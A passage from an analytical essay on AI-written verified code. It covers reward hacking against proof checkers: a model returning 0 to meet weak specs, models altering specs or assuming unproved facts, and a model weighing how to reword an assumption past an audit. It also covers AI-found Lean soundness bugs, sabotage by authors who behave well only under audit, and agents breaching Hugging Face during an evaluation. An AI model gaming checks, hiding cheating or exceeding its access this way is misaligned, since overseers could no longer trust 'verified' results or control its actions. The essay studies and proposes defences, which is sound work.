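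### A system that would settle the question

A large production system would show whether AI has removed the cost that limited AWS, if AI wrote most of the system's proofs and its owner published the hours and money spent. Better scores on short tasks will not show this. The system should store data, handle many requests at once and depend on some older software. The owner should count people's hours separately for writing specifications, reviewing them, guiding proofs, connecting old code and testing, and should also record the bill for running the models. These records should include failed attempts and cover at least two years of normal changes.

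AWS could learn something sooner by repeating its own project with AI agents. It could give them the old Java authorization engine and its documentation, without the specification or proofs that people later wrote, and ask for a verified replacement. AWS knows how long each stage took its engineers, and it could check the result against the seven mistakes found in shadow testing. The experiment would slightly favour the AI, since AWS now knows that the project is possible and how to organise it.

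If the whole job took weeks instead of four years and the specification contained few mistakes, that would show that specialists' labour had been the main obstacle, and AWS could verify much more of its software. If the proofs took days but people still spent years working out what the old engine did, AI-written proofs would help mostly with software that already has a good specification.

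## When the author of the code optimises against the checker

AWS's engineers wanted the software they verified to work. They made mistakes, such as ignoring milliseconds in the authorization engine's dates, but nobody chose those mistakes because they got past the prover. An AI model that writes verified code may have learned from thousands of verdicts of verified or rejected, or its owner may have it write thousands of programs and keep the best. Both processes favour whatever the checker accepts, including programs that pass without doing what people wanted.

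### One program or 50,000

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the programs a checker accepts violates what people wanted. Someone who takes one accepted program at random has a 0.01% chance of getting a bad one. If a search collects 50,000 accepted programs, the chance that at least one of them is bad is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − *e*⁻⁵ ≈ 99.3%.

Whether the search then picks a bad program depends on how it ranks the candidates. If the shop wants the fastest refund function, the search may pick one that skips a necessary step.

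This calculation assumes that the candidates are independent and equally likely to be bad. A model that keeps writing nearly the same program explores far fewer than 50,000 possibilities. The calculation also assumes that a bad program outscores the good ones. If all the programs score the same and the search picks one at random, the risk is 0.01% again.

A search that stops at the first program the checker accepts may return a wrong one. If *g* is the share of all attempts that are correct and accepted, and *b* is the share that are wrong but accepted, the returned program is wrong with probability *b*/(*g* + *b*).

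| Task | Correct and accepted (*g*) | Wrong but accepted (*b*) | Chance that the first accepted program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Very hard | 0.001% | 0.001% | 50% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0.001% | 100% |

A low error rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about hard ones, even if the checker is equally reliable on both.

Training can raise *b* itself. If, for illustration, each round of training increased the odds of a wrong program by 10%, they would go from 1 in 10,000 to even in 97 rounds. A fault too rare to notice before training can become common this way.

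### Where selection can act

A wrong program can earn a good verdict through any of these:

- Weak specifications. The program meets a specification that leaves out something people wanted.
- Added assumptions. The proof takes for granted the fact it was supposed to establish, or the author changes the specification.
- Trusted tools. The proof checker, or software it relies on, has a bug.
- The grading process. The software that runs the checker and records the score has a fault, or the author can influence it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which broke into the platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation scored them.

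### Programs that return zero

The clearest case of a model learning to exploit weak specifications is in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan's MIT thesis, which Tegmark supervised. Tan trained a small language model to write Dafny programs for 618 tasks, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. The model earned 1 point for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and nothing if it changed the specification or used certain known ways of switching off the verifier. Over a run with about 200,000 verifier calls, its average score on 265 other tasks rose from 0.02 to a peak of 0.58.

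Tan then read the programs that the model had written for five of those tasks. In one, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. That program gives the right answer, but writing it doesn't require the skill Tan wanted to train. Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because they met their specifications.

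Tan next had a language model rate the specifications in a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. When Tan trained on these, the score peaked at 0.25 and ended at 0.10. The difference from the original score doesn't measure how much of that score came from weak specifications, because the filter also removed easy tasks. Five tasks are too few to give a rate.

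*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results from an audit of AI-written Lean programs, including 81 tasks with flawed specifications. In 17 of these, the flaw made the specification weaker. Claude wrote and proved a program for 13 of those 17, compared with 21 of the other 64. GPT-5.4 had similar results, with 13 and 20. A weaker specification is easier to satisfy, so weak specifications will be overrepresented among accepted programs even if the model never looks for them. They made up 21% of the flawed tasks but 38% of those for which Claude produced a proof.

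### Weak proofs without gaming

Many empty proofs have a more innocent cause. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 follow an earlier team's published method for writing Python programs via Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, only 1.9% had to satisfy a condition that referred to a separate specification, and 94.7% had no condition on their results. The researchers think the model was probably copying the example in its prompt, which also had no condition on its results.

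Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires the link to a separate specification. On two sets of programming problems in Rust, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and faulty tests. If 11.5% of accepted programs were bad, a search would need about 40 independent candidates, instead of 50,000, to have a 99% chance of finding a bad one.

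Models don't take every opportunity to cheat. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) gave two models 303 logic problems to translate into Lean and prove. A model that wrote both the translation and the proof could have changed the problem to make its proof work. The study found no systematic sign of this, and 94% to 98% of the models' definite answers were correct. But it tested finished models without training them on the checker's verdicts, so it provides little evidence about what such training would do.

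Optimising for an imperfect check can even help. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model to translate engineering requirements into temporal logic, rewarding formulas that were well formed and neither contradictory nor true in every case. These checks can't establish that a formula has the same meaning as the requirement, and although 86% of the final formulas passed them, only 28% were equivalent to the reference translation. But without this stage of training, the share of equivalent formulas was more than 30% lower in relative terms. The reward may have helped because the model's formulas had so many basic faults to correct.

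### Penalising changes to the question

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, studied what happens when training punishes tampering. The team, from Berkeley and AWS, gave models fixed specifications and asked for proofs, or for programs with proofs. An automatic audit compared the specification in each answer with the original, and looked for constructs that tell the verifier to accept something without proof. The audit's verdict took precedence over the verifier's:

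| What the model submitted | Score |
|---|---|
| A verified program with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program that verifies against an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

Before this training, 10% to 45% of submissions on the Dafny tasks failed the audit, depending on model size. By the end, the largest model's failure rate was near zero on the Dafny tasks and 0.4% on a set of Python tasks. This kind of failure is largely new, because AWS's engineers had no reason to rewrite a theorem just to finish a proof.

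This is the best evidence that a simple defence works. But the rate counts only tampering that the audit recognises, and Ma and colleagues concede that their search for forbidden constructs can find only those on its list. In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model identified this and assumed the missing fact, and the verifier then reported that everything was proved. After the audit penalised it, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check. This episode belongs in the "impossible" row of the earlier table, where a program can be accepted only by cheating.

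The audit examines the finished program, not the model's reasoning. The team cites earlier research in which penalising models for reasoning that revealed cheating only taught them to hide it.

### Bugs in the proof checker

Proof assistants have bugs too. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least three of its published proofs depended on a bug, since fixed, in the software around Lean's small core. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof from the same model that compiled even though one step had no proof. A standard command that lists what a proof depends on revealed the gap. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The three proofs show that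 a model can hit on a bug that its developers have missed, but they can't support a claim about "any" loophole.

In December 2025, Rute (2025) wrote on Lean's discussion forum that AI exploiting such quirks had been "rare so far". The following summer, people who used AI to look for flaws in Lean found several.

With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found a flaw that could make Lean's core accept any theorem, even a false one. Lean (2026) announced a fix on 22 July 2026. The flaw did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

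Six days later, Lean fixed another flaw in the core, which let false proofs past even Comparator. The flaw was discovered through a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about sequences of whole numbers. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did not have the same flaw, but the disproof also exploited an unrelated one in nanoda.

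Lean's September 2026 version closed three more ways to prove a falsehood. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models. According to Lean's notes on that version, the independent checker Nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited one flaw but accepted a false proof based on another. The third flaw was in how Lean's runtime manages memory, so it did not affect checkers that run without that runtime.

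Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another flaw, which the security firm found while using GPT-5.6. The flaw was in how Lean handles text, outside its core, and it made a nonsensical proof of the theorem look valid.

HOL Light's core has a better record, with no known error of this kind since 2003, but for most of that time nobody had AI models as capable as these to search for errors.

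### Why a proof checker is still harder to fool than tests

The evidence supports the usual reply that a small proof core is much harder to exploit than a test suite. A program can pass a test suite by handling only the tested inputs correctly, as the AI-written compiler with hard-coded values did. To get a false theorem past a proof core, an author has to find a bug in a small program that experts have studied for years. All three of the September flaws needed deliberately constructed input, so an honest author would be very unlikely to trigger one.

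Fixing a bug in a proof checker's core also helps everyone who uses the checker. Once Lean's developers have fixed a bug, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version, which will probably expose any false proof that exploited the bug. Weak specifications have to be fixed one program at a time, because each program has its own.

The reply therefore deals fairly well with the proof core but hardly addresses specifications. The small model in Tan's experiment succeeded by returning 0, without exploiting a bug in Dafny. A model that optimises for getting programs accepted will usually find the easiest route first, which at present is to exploit a weak specification.

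*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a proof of safety depends on the consistency of the logic behind it, which nobody can prove within that same logic. This dependence remains even if the checker has no bugs, but it is a much smaller worry than a missing line in a specification, because mathematicians have long relied on similar logics.

### What the defences catch

Auditing a proof's assumptions takes little work and catches many errors. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which proves statements about formal models of games, tested this with planted errors. Lean and a separate audit of the theorem statements together caught all 12 invalid proofs and all six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never occur. They missed every error in the models' rules, as well as theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of a model. Checking the logic can't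 find such errors, because each of these theorems follows from its premises.

Rechecking proofs with an independent program takes little time. Lean's *Checker “kiota”* lists one such program's times as under three minutes for the proofs about AWS's policy language Cedar and 37 minutes for Lean's main mathematical library. In a talk, Lean (2026) recommends comparing several checkers, because disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would reveal. If two checkers each wrongly accept 1 in 10,000 false proofs, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 1 in 100 million. That calculation fails if an author looks for a flaw in each checker and combines them, as happened with the Collatz disproof. More checkers still help, because the author has to find another bug for each one.

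Having different authors write the specification and the code stops the code's author from weakening the specification, but the specification can still be wrong. When *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* separated the translation of a problem from its proof, unfaithful translations still appeared, but at a different stage. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* suggests that it would also be useful to have a model compare specifications directly. GPT-5.4 flagged 72 of the flawed specifications this way, with eight false alarms, but only 41 while trying to prove programs against them.

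Engineers can also test a specification with deliberately wrong programs. If the verifier accepts a refund function that refuses everyone, the specification is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues used a quicker method that tries a specification on correct and incorrect outputs. They applied this method, and a check of what each specification assumed about its inputs, to 1,316 verified programs that had already passed hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed both. The other programs seemed to work, but their proofs did not establish that they would.

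This method also has limits. Brugger and colleagues note that verifying many altered programs takes a lot of computing. The verifier may also reject an altered program just because its loop now needs a slightly different invariant, which makes the specification look stronger than it is. Engineers can only try the wrong programs they think of, but a search may find others.

None of these defences would have caught every bug in the AI-written version of zlib, since the two described in *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* were outside what its proofs covered. Nobody has suggested that the AI exploited either of these ordinary gaps, but a model under stronger pressure to get its programs accepted might have done so.

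### Optimisation and sabotage

The models in these studies did what earned a reward, or what their instructions and examples suggested. None of the studies shows a model trying to make the finished program fail. OpenAI's models broke Lean's core because a researcher was looking for flaws, so that result is evidence of ability, not intent.

A model that cheats only for reward has no reason to continue once a defence removes the reward, which fits the results of Ma and colleagues. An author who wants to do harm might behave perfectly under audit and wait for a program that matters. Such an author would also choose a different kind of fault. The refund rule from the start requires only that the function never approve more than the limit. If the limit is 10,000 cents and the shop has refunded nothing yet, the function may approve or refuse each amount from 1 to 10,000 cents, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns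 of decisions satisfy the rule. Blind optimisation would tend to find a simple one, such as refusing everything, which the shop would notice on the first day. A saboteur could pick one that refuses only a few amounts that testers are unlikely to try.

A complete specification removes this freedom. If it requires the function to approve *exactly* when *a* lies between 0 and *L* − *r*, a saboteur has no choice about the answers. The author could still make the function slow or make it leak information through its timing, unless the specification covers those too. AWS's theorems about s2n-bignum are close to complete, because they fix the result and limit what else may change. Code proved to meet such a specification is the safest to accept from an untrusted author. Limits on an AI agent's actions protect much less against sabotage, because they deliberately leave most decisions to the agent.

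It also matters who writes the specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro would keep under human control. If models draft specifications and people often approve wrong ones, a model intent on sabotage could get harmful code past the checker without exploiting a bug.

### Measuring the effect of selection

Researchers could measure how strongly optimisation favours programs that exploit weak specifications by training several copies of one model on the same tasks and planting weak specifications in a known share of them. One copy would learn only from the verifier's results. A second would also have its assumptions audited, and a third would train only on specifications that had rejected incorrect programs in tests. After each round, the researchers would compare a sample of accepted programs with trusted solutions that the models had never seen. They would also let each model write 1, 100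 or 10,000 candidates and submit the best.

If the share of accepted programs that are bad stayed flat as training and search increased, an AI author's incentives would matter little, and AWS's experience with honest engineers would be a fair guide. If the share rose only in the copy without defences, the defences would be working. If it rose in every copy, a "verified" verdict on AI-written code would deserve less trust than the same verdict on an engineer's code. The samples would have to be large, because showing with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted programs are bad would require researchers to examine about 30,000 and find no bad ones.

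Researchers could test for sabotage differently, by instructing a strong model to write programs that pass verification but do something the owner would object to, mixing them with ordinary programs, and having experts try to pick them out. They should run the test once with complete specifications, such as those for AWS's cryptographic routines, and once with partial ones, such as the cap on refunds. The difference in results would show how much of the protection comes from the specification and how much from the reviewers.

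For the proof checkers, the number to watch is how many new flaws a fixed amount of AI searching finds each month. If the count for Lean falls to zero and stays there while the models doing the searching keep improving, people will have good reason to trust Lean's core as they now trust HOL Light's.
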